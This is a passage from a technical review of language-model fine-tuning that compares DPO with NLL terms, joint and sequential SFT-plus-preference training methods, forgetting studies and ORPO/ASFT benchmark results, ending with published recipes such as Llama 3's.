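Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that the preference parts of both losses already contain $-\log P_w$. They suggest that the separate SFT term may therefore be redundant, so they tested both methods after an SFT stage instead. The argument is stronger for ASFT than for ORPO, because the additional logarithm in ORPO's preference part can cancel the effect of $-\log P_w$, as it does in this example.

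### DPO with an NLL term

An NLL term can also fix DPO's indifference to a shared fall in probability. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\big(-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

Lambda multiplies the SFT term here, whereas in ORPO it multiplies the preference term. A small lambda therefore makes this loss mostly DPO but makes ORPO's loss mostly SFT.

The NLL term can limit the kind of over-optimisation that poor coverage allows. In the earlier example with three answers, DPO's loss did not change when A and B each fell from 0.5 to 0.45 and C, which is not in the data, rose to 0.1. If A is a chosen answer, its NLL rises from 0.69 to 0.80, so the combined loss penalises this change. The term protects only what the chosen answers contain, and it trains the model to imitate poor chosen answers as readily as good ones.

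The best weight for the SFT term seems to be small. In February 2026, Yuan and colleagues, who developed Hybrid-DPO, tried weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 with an SFT version of Llama 3 8B, and 0.03 worked best. They stopped at 0.5 because the two parts of the loss were about equal at the start of training at that weight, and they wanted the SFT part to act as a regulariser.

DPO's loss always starts at 0.69, so if the two terms contribute equally at a weight of 0.5, the NLL is about 1.4. This is plausible as an average per token but far too small for a whole answer, so the 0.03 presumably applies to an average. A developer whose code sums the NLL over all tokens would need a much smaller weight for the same effect.

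With a weight of 0.03, the SFT (NLL) term supplies roughly 6% of the initial loss, almost the reverse of the split in the ORPO example. It may contribute an even smaller share of the gradient that raises the chosen answer's probability. For a 200-token answer and the beta of 0.01 from Yuan and colleagues' controlled comparison, the initial gradient with respect to the answer's total log-probability has a magnitude of 0.005 from the DPO term and 0.00015 from the SFT term, or 3% as much.

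The term raised the length-controlled win rate 1.8 points above DPO's but left the raw win rate at 21.9%. Yuan and colleagues also chose the weight by its score on AlpacaEval 2, the same benchmark they used for the comparison. This choice favours the version with the extra term. A gain this small from one run is therefore weak evidence.

In other experiments, the term did harm. Zhao and colleagues added an SFT loss to length-normalised DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 44.3% to 39.9% with GPT-4 as judge, but only from 61.4% to 60.4% with Llama 3 70B as judge. The model had written the chosen answers itself, so it may have had little to gain from imitating them.

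Chen and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write their penalty on larger falls in the chosen answer's probability as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \delta\right)$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is the fall in the chosen answer's log-probability that the developer will accept. If the log-probability drops from −40 to −45, the penalty is zero when $\delta$ is 10 and $3\lambda$ when $\delta$ is 2. An ordinary NLL term would still favour raising the log-probability in both cases.

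All three teams started from models that had been through SFT, and none of these results suggests that the NLL term could replace SFT. Yuan and colleagues ran SFT at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and their controlled DPO comparison at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, forty times lower. At that rate, a term with a weight of 0.03 can stabilise a model that can already answer, but it would teach a base model very little. DPO also needs a reference model, and without an SFT stage the only obvious candidate is the base model. A developer could raise both the learning rate and the weight of the NLL term until the run taught the model to answer, but the result would be much closer to ORPO than to ordinary DPO.

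## How can demonstrations and preference pairs be trained together?

A developer can train on demonstrations (the example answers used in SFT) and preference pairs together by alternating between two losses, scoring both kinds of data on one scale, or merging two separately trained models. Each method beat two-stage training in its developers' experiments, but some of the two-stage models in those comparisons were unusually weak. SFT also seems to cause more forgetting than DPO, which weakens the main argument for joint training.

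ORPO and similar losses need a rejected answer for every chosen one, so they can't use most demonstrations. Two-stage training can use both datasets, but nothing in the second stage directly keeps the SFT loss low on the demonstrations. DPO's pull towards the reference model helps only indirectly, because DPO measures change from that model on the answers in the preference data. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue that this pull cannot prevent forgetting when the two datasets differ.

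### When the second stage undoes the first

Fernando and colleagues judge a model by a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Each loss has its own dataset, and lambda multiplies the DPO part.

A model with a single weight $w$ could have an SFT loss of $(w-1)^2$ and a DPO loss of $(w+1)^2$. With lambda at 0.5, the mixed loss is lowest at $w = 0$, where it equals 1. Training on one loss until it stops falling, and then on the other, instead leaves the weight at the second loss's optimum, either 1 or −1. The mixed loss there is 2, and longer training doesn't reduce it.

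Fernando and colleagues prove that something similar can happen in a simplified language model. For some datasets, sequential training stays a fixed distance above the lowest mixed loss, whatever the value of lambda between 0 and 1 and however many steps each stage takes. If training alternates between the losses instead, the gap shrinks at least as fast as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Increasing $T$ from 10,000 to a million makes that bound about 6.7 times smaller.

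The proof assumes that a model scores each answer with a weighted sum of fixed features, which describes a real language model only if training changes just the output layer. It shows that bad datasets exist but doesn't show that they are common. It also assumes long training in both stages, whereas developers often stop DPO after one epoch at a low learning rate.

The proof covers DPO followed by SFT, as when a developer adds new skills to a finished chat model. It does not cover the usual order, in which SFT comes first.

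### Alternating between the two losses

Fernando and colleagues propose two algorithms. One of them, ALRIGHT, updates the model on a single randomly chosen loss at each step, DPO with probability lambda and SFT otherwise. On average, this has the same effect as training on the mixed loss.

MAXRIGHT chooses the loss that is further from its optimum. It compares

$$\lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \mathcal{L}^*_{\text{DPO}}) \quad\text{with}\quad (1-\lambda)\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \mathcal{L}^*_{\text{SFT}})$$

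and trains on the larger, where the starred values are the lowest each loss can reach. Suppose the DPO loss is 0.3 above its minimum and the SFT loss 0.2 above its own. With lambda at 0.5, the next step uses DPO (0.15 against 0.10). With lambda at 0.25, it uses SFT (0.075 against 0.15).

MAXRIGHT needs the minimum of each loss in advance. Fernando and colleagues estimate these minima with a separate run for each loss, and can reuse the estimates for other values of lambda. Computing both losses at every step is slow, so they also tried computing them less often. When they did so only every 1,000 steps, the model swung back and forth between the two objectives.

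They tested both algorithms on Llama 3 8B, using human preference pairs and GPT-4-written demonstrations. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with reference answers from the preference data's test set. The three figures in each cell are for lambda at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The sequential runs split training between SFT and DPO in the ratios 3:1, 2:2 and 1:3.

| Method | Win rate (%) | MMLU (%) |
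|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2 / 65.6 / 59.4 | 73.2 / 72.8 / 72.7 |
| Mixed loss at every step | 81.9 / 84.2 / 88.4 | 73.5 / 73.4 / 72.3 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 / 85.8 / 87.3 | 74.7 / 72.7 / 75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 / 86.1 / 83.8 | 72.4 / 73.4 / 74.2 |

The joint methods lead by 19 to 31 points on win rate. On MMLU the differences are small, and the claim that ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT consistently beat the baselines is wrong, because in two of the three settings one of them scored below sequential training.

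Forgetting doesn't obviously explain the gap in win rates. The notation for the sequential runs lists SFT first, which suggests they ended with DPO. If so, those models did worst on the kind of prompt they had trained on most recently. Poor settings for the sequential runs could also produce the gap.

The mixed loss did about as well as the two new algorithms, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, but with Llama its runs took up to 58% longer than sequential training. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added very little time. Fernando and colleagues attribute the mixed loss's extra time to keeping the computations for both losses in memory. A developer can avoid much of this by computing the two gradients one after the other and adding them before updating the weights.

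DPO still needs a reference model in a joint run. For their DPO-first experiments, Fernando and colleagues made one by running SFT on the chosen answers, as the original DPO paper advises. A method meant to combine the two stages can therefore still include a preliminary SFT run.

### Scoring all the data on one scale

Unified Fine-Tuning removes the second loss altogether. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *UFT*, treat a demonstration as an answer that has received the highest possible score. The procedure has three steps:

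1. Give every demonstration a score of 1.
2. Add the preference data, with a score between 0 and 1 for each answer.
3. Train the base model on everything, so that its implied reward for each answer approaches the answer's score.

With squared error, the loss for one answer with score $r$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UFT}} = \big(\sigma(\beta\Delta) - r\big)^2 $$

where $\Delta$ is the same log-ratio as in DPO. At the start, it is zero and $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is 0.5. Training therefore makes a demonstration more likely, makes an answer with a score of 0.2 less likely, and leaves an answer with a score of 0.5 alone. Each answer has its own target, so the method doesn't need pairs.

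On demonstrations, this method is close to ordinary SFT. Wang, Bi and colleagues used a beta of 0.01, at which the push to raise a demonstration's probability weakens by only 23% once its log-probability has risen by 40. They credit the method's results to staying near the base model. But the logistic function never reaches the target of 1, so the loss keeps pushing a demonstration's probability further from the reference model's.

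The UFT team trained Mistral 7B and Qwen 32B on 20,000 UltraChat dialogues and 20,000 examples from HelpSteer2, a preference dataset. The two-stage models used the same data in sequence. UNA, the team's earlier method for training on scored answers, uses the same kind of loss as UFT. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

| Training | Mistral: MT-Bench | Mistral: AlpacaEval | Mistral: IFEval | Qwen: MT-Bench | Qwen: AlpacaEval | Qwen: IFEval |
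|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.33 | 8.07 | 29.5 | 7.85 | 8.34 | 47.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 4.81 | 1.05 | 26.6 | 8.64 | 9.83 | 47.5 |
| SFT, then UNA | 5.24 | 1.34 | 26.8 | 8.57 | 13.75 | 57.3 |
| UFT on both datasets | 6.78 | 8.28 | 46.0 | 8.67 | 13.79 | 64.1 |

UFT looks far better than two-stage training on Mistral because the second stage badly damaged the models. After DPO, answers were on average six times as long as after SFT, and nearly as long as the base model's. In the Zephyr experiments, however, DPO after SFT improved Mistral's MT-Bench score. UFT therefore avoided a failure that a well-tuned DPO stage also avoids.

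The Qwen results are a fairer test than the Mistral results. Comparing UFT with SFT followed by UNA comes closest to isolating the effect of merging the stages, because both use a similar loss on the same data. They practically tied on chat, but UFT scored nearly 7 points higher on IFEval. Wang, Bi and colleagues conclude that larger models suffer less from sequential training, but the failure of the Mistral baselines accounts for much of the difference between the two models' results.

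They also kept the HelpSteer2 data fixed and varied the number of demonstrations from 16,000 to 260,000. Mistral's TruthfulQA score fell from 56.7 to 50.2, and MT-Bench moved between 6.25 and 6.83 with no clear trend. This agrees with the finding that chat performance levels off after about 20,000 UltraChat dialogues. In a joint run, extra demonstrations can also dilute the preference data.

### Training separately, then merging

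*PAFT* (parallel training for fine-tuning; Pentyala, Wang and colleagues, 2024) runs SFT and DPO in parallel, as two separate LoRA runs from the same base model. Each run produces a set of changes to the base model's weights, and the method then merges the two sets.

Merging can go wrong when both runs change the same weights. To limit this, they add a penalty to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\lVert \delta_{\text{SFT}} \rVert_1$$

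Here $\delta_{\text{SFT}}$ is the set of changes that SFT makes. The penalty is the sum of their absolute values, weighted by $\lambda$, and it leaves more than 90% of the changes close to zero.

Task Arithmetic and TIES usually worked best of the five merging methods tested. Task Arithmetic adds the weight changes from SFT and DPO. TIES first discards small changes, then, where the remaining changes have opposite signs, keeps only those with the sign that has the larger total. If SFT raises a weight by 0.3 and DPO lowers it by 0.1, Task Arithmetic can add them to get +0.2, while TIES keeps only the +0.3.

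DPO's changes were already sparse without a penalty, and Pentyala and colleagues don't explain why. One likely reason is DPO's lower learning rate, which was a fortieth of SFT's in the Zephyr settings they used. They counted any change below 0.00001 as zero, and smaller steps leave more changes below that threshold.

The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Merged models appear with the best of the five merging methods.

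| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 63.5 | 58.8 |
| Sparse SFT, then DPO | 63.9 | 58.9 |
| SFT and DPO, merged | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| Sparse SFT and DPO, merged (PAFT) | 65.2 | 66.3 |

On Mistral, PAFT scored 1.4 points higher than the better sequential model, and even its weakest merging method was slightly ahead. On Llama, PAFT led by over 7 points, but applying DPO to the SFT model had lowered its score by almost 4 points. Pentyala and colleagues took their settings from a Mistral recipe, and those settings may not suit Llama.

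None of the six benchmarks tests conversation. Mistral trained with DPO alone averaged 63.3 on them, almost as high as with both stages. Other tests of this type also showed little harm from skipping SFT. The DPO half of PAFT starts from a base model, so it faces the cold start that hurts chat and maths. It is unclear from the averages whether merging in SFT's changes makes up for this. Two PAFT models did well on AlpacaEval, but they started from different models and had no sequentially trained versions to compare against.

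### A preference-like signal from demonstrations

Intuitive Fine-Tuning drops preference data. During SFT, a model always predicts the next token after a correct beginning. In use, it has to continue from its own earlier choices, including its mistakes. Hua, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Intuitive Fine-Tuning*, regard this difference as the main weakness of SFT, and reduce it by mixing the model's own predictions into its input:

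$$\hat{s}_i = (1-\lambda)\,s_i + \lambda\,\pi_\theta(s_{i-1})$$

Here $s_i$ is the correct input at position $i$, $\pi_\theta(s_{i-1})$ is the model's prediction from the previous position, and lambda is the share of the input that comes from that prediction. Suppose the demonstration is "Chlorophyll breaks down" and the model would have written "fades" as the second word. If lambda is 0.2, the model must predict "down" from an input that is roughly 80% "breaks" and 20% "fades".

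The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N}\sum_{i=n}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid \hat{s}_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the correct next token. The double sum counts the first token once and the hundredth token 100 times. Hua and colleagues' initial definition of the loss implies the reverse, with early tokens counting most, so the intended weighting is uncertain.

Hua and colleagues compared Intuitive Fine-Tuning with SFT on Mistral 7B, using the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score. Starting from the base model, with 120,000 examples, Intuitive Fine-Tuning scored 13.3% and SFT scored 8.7%. Starting from a model already trained with SFT on UltraChat, Intuitive Fine-Tuning scored 14.3% and a second round of SFT scored 7.1%. They also ran DPO and ORPO from both starting points.

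These gains are large for a method that uses only demonstrations, but they come from one model, and it is unclear how the method scales. The signal is also narrower than a preference, because it teaches a model to recover from its own wording but cannot show which of two fluent answers people would reject.

Hua and colleagues also tested their method on a small game in which an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. DPO came closest to the best possible policy, and their method came closer than SFT or ORPO. However, they measured closeness by the distance between network weights, and networks with different weights can play the same way.

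### Which stage causes the forgetting

The argument for joint training depends on the claim that DPO erases what SFT taught. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured how much each method damages a model's general abilities. They trained seven released chat models, with up to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data, and compared each with its original version on 28 benchmarks.

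SFT lowered scores far more than DPO did. With training conditions matched to rule out differences in data, scores fell by an average of 12.66% after SFT and 2.71% after DPO. These are relative changes, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as 10%.

After SFT, Llama models' ability to follow instructions was 13.5% below the original. Running DPO next reduced that gap to 1.7% and raised their answers' coverage of relevant information from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above.

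The average includes changes in style as well as lost knowledge. Gemma's answers became 39.3% less verbose after SFT, and the average also counts reduced use of bullet points. A law firm might welcome both changes. But factual and technical skills also fell after SFT, by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, while DPO largely preserved these skills.

PAFT's own baselines fit this pattern. Mistral's MMLU score fell from 63.7 to 62.6 after SFT and stayed at 62.6 when DPO followed. DPO alone raised it from 63.7 to 64.2.

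Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, looked at individual questions, since learning one fact doesn't make up for losing another. They count a question as forgotten if a model answered it correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. Some of those first answers were lucky guesses, so they subtract the share that chance would produce:

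$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

Here $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training, and $k$ is the number of options per question. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, chance accounts for 2% of all questions. With raw forgetting at 10%, that leaves 8%. (They give about 6% for this example, which doesn't match their formula.)

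Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting. Instruction tuning caused the most forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge, and improved performance in maths. The study did not isolate DPO, so its results can't show which stage caused the forgetting. They do suggest that models trained with widely used pipelines forget less than earlier research on sequential training implied.

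If SFT causes most of the damage, joint training addresses the smaller problem. It keeps the SFT loss active to the end of training, which protects what the demonstrations taught but could further erode what the model knew before SFT. However, CapTrack compares each model with its original version and does not measure the specialised skills that SFT added, which joint training is supposed to protect.

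The case for training on both together is stronger when SFT comes second. A developer who uses new demonstrations to add legal skills to a finished chat model is in the situation that Fernando and colleagues' proof describes and that CapTrack found most damaging. Mixing preference pairs into that SFT run is a reasonable precaution, although CapTrack did not test it.

### The case for separate stages

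Separate stages are easier to tune than a joint run. Each stage has its own learning rate and stopping point, whereas ALRIGHT, MAXRIGHT and UFT apply one learning-rate schedule to both demonstrations and preference pairs. Joint training also requires choosing a balance between the datasets, and changing that balance means repeating the whole run.

A developer can also reuse an SFT checkpoint. Gorbatovski and colleagues started all eight of their preference methods from the same seven SFT models. With a joint loss, each of those 56 combinations would have needed its own training on the demonstrations. If DPO goes wrong, the developer can restart from the checkpoint. PAFT keeps some of this flexibility because it runs SFT and preference training separately, but Pentyala and colleagues acknowledge that the merged model is awkward to update. Further SFT may erase what the model learned earlier,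 and the alternative is to train a new SFT model and merge again.

Harmon and colleagues found that merging did not reliably help with forgetting either. In Thede and colleagues' experiments, merging a trained model with its original version preserved more general ability only by giving up some of the new legal skill. LoRA involved the same trade-off.

Replay is a remedy that needs less compute. It mixes some of the old training data into the new stage. In a DPO run of 2,000 updates, taking one SFT step on old demonstrations for every nine DPO steps adds only about 220 updates. There is little direct evidence that this works between SFT and DPO. Harmon and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which replaying examples written by the model itself reduced forgetting, but that was between successive rounds of SFT. When Thede and colleagues removed the general data from their legal training mixture,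 some abilities got worse and others improved.

Replay is also very close to joint training. Taking one SFT step for every nine DPO steps is the same, on average, as running ALRIGHT with lambda at 0.9, except that replay starts from a finished SFT model. A developer can therefore keep the two-stage pipeline, check whether DPO has damaged any skill learned from the demonstrations, and add SFT steps to the second stage only if it has.

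## Do single-stage methods match two stages when both are tuned?

Single-stage training scored well below two-stage training in the most direct test on chat. ORPO trained from a base model had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, while ORPO's preference term alone, applied after SFT on the same data, reached 24.1%. Adding an SFT stage did not raise the score unless the second stage also dropped the SFT term from its loss. However, in several comparisons that term protected maths scores that other preference losses lowered.

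### What a fair comparison holds equal

Single-stage and two-stage methods should be compared on the same training data. In Hua and colleagues' experiments with Mistral 7B, SFT followed by DPO won 91.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 1, and ORPO from the base model won 85.1%. But the two-stage model had also trained on 200,000 UltraChat dialogues, which the ORPO model had not. SFT on those dialogues, with no preference stage, scored 86.7%, so the extra data was enough to overtake ORPO.

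For the data to be equal, the answers must also come from the same source. The vulnerability study by Li and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, so we can't use it to compare one-stage and two-stage training.

Both approaches should also get the same number of passes through the data, which they didn't in the original ORPO tests by Hong and colleagues, and they should be tuned with equal effort. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that the best learning rate differs between preference methods and greatly affects their scores. They suspect that earlier researchers underestimated this and compared new methods with poorly tuned baselines.

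Finally, a fair comparison needs the same judge for every model. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024), which proposes another single-step method, replaced ArenaHard's default judge, GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4o. Its scores differed so much from those in *SimPO* that ranking models from the two papers together would be misleading.

### Converting ORPO and ASFT to two stages

Gorbatovski and colleagues met most of these conditions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback throughout, using the chosen answers for SFT and the full pairs for preference optimisation. "Full loss" in the table means the SFT term plus the preference term. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

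| Starting model | Training | Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Base | ORPO, full loss | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| Base | ASFT, full loss | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| SFT | ORPO, full loss | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT | ASFT, full loss | $7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| SFT | ORPO, preference part only | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 24.1% | 15.3% |
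| SFT | ASFT, preference part only | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 16.4% | 10.6% |
| SFT | DPO | – | 23.4% | 17.5% |

The two-stage models had one pass of SFT and one of preference optimisation, which together process three answers per prompt. The single-stage models had one or two passes, and two passes process four answers per prompt. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched 24 combinations for the single-stage models (one or two passes, three learning rates and four values of lambda) and three learning rates for the preference stage after SFT. So neither the amount of training nor the size of the search favoured two stages.

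The standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 are below one point, so ORPO's 9.3-point gain from conversion is far too large to be evaluation noise. Converted ORPO scores about the same as DPO, slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly lower on ArenaHard.

ASFT gained much less. Its rise from 14.5% to 16.4% is under two standard errors, although the ArenaHard gain is clearer. Part of the shortfall may come from the lack of a scaling factor like DPO's beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one to the preference parts of both ASFT and ORPO in later two-stage runs that began with SFT on UltraChat. Tuning it raised ASFT's AlpacaEval 2 score by 8.3 points and ORPO's by 3.5.

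Their more general explanation is that ASFT scores each answer separately. Suppose the log-odds are 3 for a chosen answer and 1 for the rejected one. ORPO's preference loss depends on the gap of 2 and is only 0.13. ASFT's is 1.36, nearly all from the rejected answer, so training keeps lowering that answer's probability even though the model already ranks the pair correctly. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this takes up capacity the model could use for harder pairs. Methods that compare the two answers beat those that score them separately on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but results on a 3B model were mixed.

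### Why keeping the SFT term hurts

The runs that kept the full loss after an SFT stage help separate the effect of adding that stage from the effect of dropping the SFT term from the loss. Adding only the SFT stage lowered ORPO's score from 14.8% to 13.4%, a difference that could be noise. Removing the SFT term from the second stage then raised the score by 10.7 points.

Gorbatovski and colleagues had predicted that removing the SFT term would improve ASFT and ORPO, because the preference losses of both already contain an NLL component. That redundancy would explain why removing the term does no harm, but not why it helps so much. The explanation also fits ASFT better than ORPO, yet ASFT gained only 5 points, about half as much as ORPO.

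A likelier explanation is that the SFT term counteracts the preference term. In the earlier example of a single ORPO step with lambda at 1, the full loss widened the gap between the two log-probabilities by 0.58 units, while the preference term alone would have widened it by 1.58. Real gradients vary from pair to pair, but there is less reason to accept this smaller increase when the model has already had SFT on these chosen answers.

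The learning rate could explain some of the difference. After SFT, ORPO's full loss did best at $1 \times 10^{-6}$, the highest rate tested in that setting. When training started from the base model, the same loss used a rate ten times higher. Testing higher rates after SFT might have improved on 13.4%.

In the single-stage search, lambda also worked best at the largest value tested, 1.0, and ORPO's best learning rate was again the highest tested. A larger lambda makes the full loss more like the preference part alone. With lambda at 1, ASFT gives the NLL of the chosen answer twice as much weight as the penalty on the rejected one. The ratio falls to 1.1 with lambda at 10, and to 1 without the SFT term. Single-stage ORPO might therefore improve with further tuning, but it would have to gain 9 points to catch up.

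The experiment doesn't include training the base model on the preference part of the loss alone, which would show whether the SFT stage still matters once the SFT term is gone. In the similar earlier experiment with different amounts of UltraChat, ORPO and ASFT ran without the SFT term and did better after some SFT, but the learning rates may have been too low for a base model.

### Two earlier comparisons

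Results from 2024 are more favourable to ORPO. Hua and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DPO and with the full ORPO loss, both from the base model and after SFT on UltraChat. The last column averages five tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| DPO from the base model | 8.6% | 58.3 |
| ORPO from the base model | 12.3% | 57.7 |
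| SFT, then DPO | 13.7% | 57.5 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 12.3% | 57.4 |

Two-stage DPO leads single-stage ORPO by only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, even though it trains on 200,000 extra dialogues. If the standard errors resemble those in the newer test, this gap could be due to chance. Hua and colleagues conclude that direct training avoids a conflict between the SFT and preference objectives and gives better, more stable results, but the five-test averages are too close to support this for ORPO.

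Hua and colleagues found that an SFT stage added nothing to ORPO, and Gorbatovski and colleagues later found the same with Llama. Both results are for the full ORPO loss. Hua and colleagues did not try ORPO's preference part alone, the version that did best after SFT in 2026.

Meng and colleagues also kept ORPO's SFT term. They started ORPO from the same SFT models as DPO, which they considered a fairer comparison. They report that this worked better than starting from base models, but give no scores for the base-model runs. Neither the later Llama test nor Hua and colleagues' experiment confirmed the advantage. If Meng and colleagues used their usual range of learning rates, which went no higher than $1 \times 10^{-6}$, the base models may have learned too slowly.

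Their search was otherwise thorough. They tuned each method's settings, including values of lambda up to 2 for ORPO, and used one pass through the preference data. The first two models below were trained with SFT on UltraChat and then on UltraFeedback. The Instruct models were already tuned to follow instructions and were trained on pairs of their own answers. Each cell gives ORPO's score first, then DPO's.

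| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard | GSM8K | GSM8K before preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 14.7 / 15.1 | 7.0 / 10.4 | 42.2 / 21.8 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 12.2 / 18.2 | 10.8 / 15.9 | 50.0 / 38.7 | 46.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 24.5 / 26.8 | 20.8 / 16.3 | 36.9 / 40.3 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 28.5 / 40.3 | 25.8 / 32.6 | 64.6 / 49.8 | 68.7 |

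DPO beat ORPO on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score in all four settings, by 0.4 to 11.8 points. ORPO won only on ArenaHard with Mistral Instruct. Every model started with SFT or instruction tuning, so these rows don't test single-stage training. They are closer to Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs with the full loss after SFT, and the scores for the Llama model trained on UltraChat are similar, at 12.2% and 13.4%.

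### The SFT term and maths

ORPO looks much better on maths. It scored at least 11 points higher than DPO on GSM8K in three of the four settings, and twice it improved on the starting model. Meng and colleagues suggest that ORPO's SFT term protected the model's maths ability.

Their other results support them. They tested nine preference methods, four of which include an SFT term: ORPO, CPO and two older ranking methods, RRHF and SLiC-HF. With both Llama models, these four all scored below the other five on AlpacaEval 2 and above all five on GSM8K. The pattern doesn't hold consistently with Mistral. The four also lack a reference model, but the SFT term is the more plausible cause, because SimPO lacks a reference model too and scored in the same range as the other methods without an SFT term.

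Knowledge editing is a similar case. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) trained a model to apply a corrected fact in both English and Chinese. After an SFT stage, ORPO raised all four test scores by between 2.6 and 3.3 points. DPO lowered all four, one by 2.9 points and another by almost nothing. The paper attributes this to DPO's lack of an NLL term. An edited fact usually has one correct answer, so it makes sense to keep raising that answer's probability.

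Preference training without an SFT term doesn't have to lower maths scores. The drops in Meng and colleagues' tests came after training on general chat prompts. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on maths solutions and then on maths preference pairs. The average score on six maths tests was 24.0% after SFT, and DPO and the preference part of ORPO each raised it to 32.8%. A program checked the answers, so an AI judge's bias cannot explain the gain. But the experiment had no single-stage run, so the direct evidence against single-stage training still comes from one 8B model and chat benchmarks scored by AI judges.

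### When the data is not fixed

Gorbatovski and colleagues used fixed preference pairs and caution that their conclusions may not hold when the model keeps producing new answers during training. Two studies of other training methods give reasons for this caution.

*SRFT* (2025) combined SFT with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems by adding the two losses. In a preliminary experiment, the combined run trained more efficiently than SFT followed by reinforcement learning, whatever the length of the SFT stage. The paper suggests that a separate reinforcement learning stage can make a model forget what SFT taught it. This is evidence for a single stage, but reinforcement learning rewards answers the model has just written, while ORPO learns from pairs prepared in advance. Demonstrations may be more useful in reinforcement learning because they show the model solutions it would not find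 itself.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tested Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a preference method that runs in several rounds, on instruction-tuned models with and without an additional SFT stage first. Llama's length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o were almost the same, 45.3% without the extra stage and 44.9% with it. Mistral's were 18.4% without it and 12.6% with it. The SFT stage alone had lowered Mistral's score against another GPT-4 version by 3.6 points, which the paper gives as a plausible cause of the gap. Even the runs without the extra stage relied on earlier instruction tuning, so the result is a reason not to repeat SFT on a finished chat model but is little evidence about starting from a base model.

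### Reasons to choose a single stage

Limited memory is a weaker reason to train in one stage than it first appears. SimPO, which needs no reference model, used about 10% less memory per GPU and 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation when Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on eight H100 GPUs. Storing DPO's reference probabilities in advance would remove the memory difference. ORPO's preference part also needs no reference model when used after SFT, so a developer can save the memory and still train in two stages.

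A developer without a separate SFT dataset can still train in two stages by using the chosen answers as SFT data, as in the direct test. With a single run, though, the developer doesn't have to choose settings for two stages or manage a checkpoint between them.

A single stage can also save computation, but only if the run is short. One pass of ORPO processes two answers per prompt, compared with three for one pass of SFT followed by one pass on the pairs. Two passes of ORPO process four, and the best value of lambda in the direct test worked especially well after two passes. A single stage is therefore most attractive for a quick first model, or for a task with few correct answers, where the SFT term is worth keeping anyway. In the second case, a developer should still compare it with an SFT stage followed by training on the full loss, since the chat results don't show which would do better.

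## What do published training recipes do?

Most developers still train a model to imitate example answers before they run DPO, although they don't always call this SFT. Many now add reinforcement learning, either before or after DPO. Their reports show which sequences of stages can produce a good model, but few include the ablation needed to show whether SFT was necessary.

### How the order has changed

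*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its open Llama 3 models in several rounds, each consisting of SFT followed by DPO. A reward model picked the best of several generated answers to each prompt, and Meta added the chosen answers to the SFT data. For DPO, Meta mainly used the newest preference pairs, collected with the best models from earlier rounds, so that the answers in them resembled what the model being trained would write.

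Meta used a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$ for DPO, the same as for SFT on its largest models and 20 times Zephyr's DPO rate. It also added an NLL term to the DPO loss. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, Meta chose DPO over PPO because DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better. This compares two ways of using preferences, so it isn't evidence about whether SFT can be skipped.

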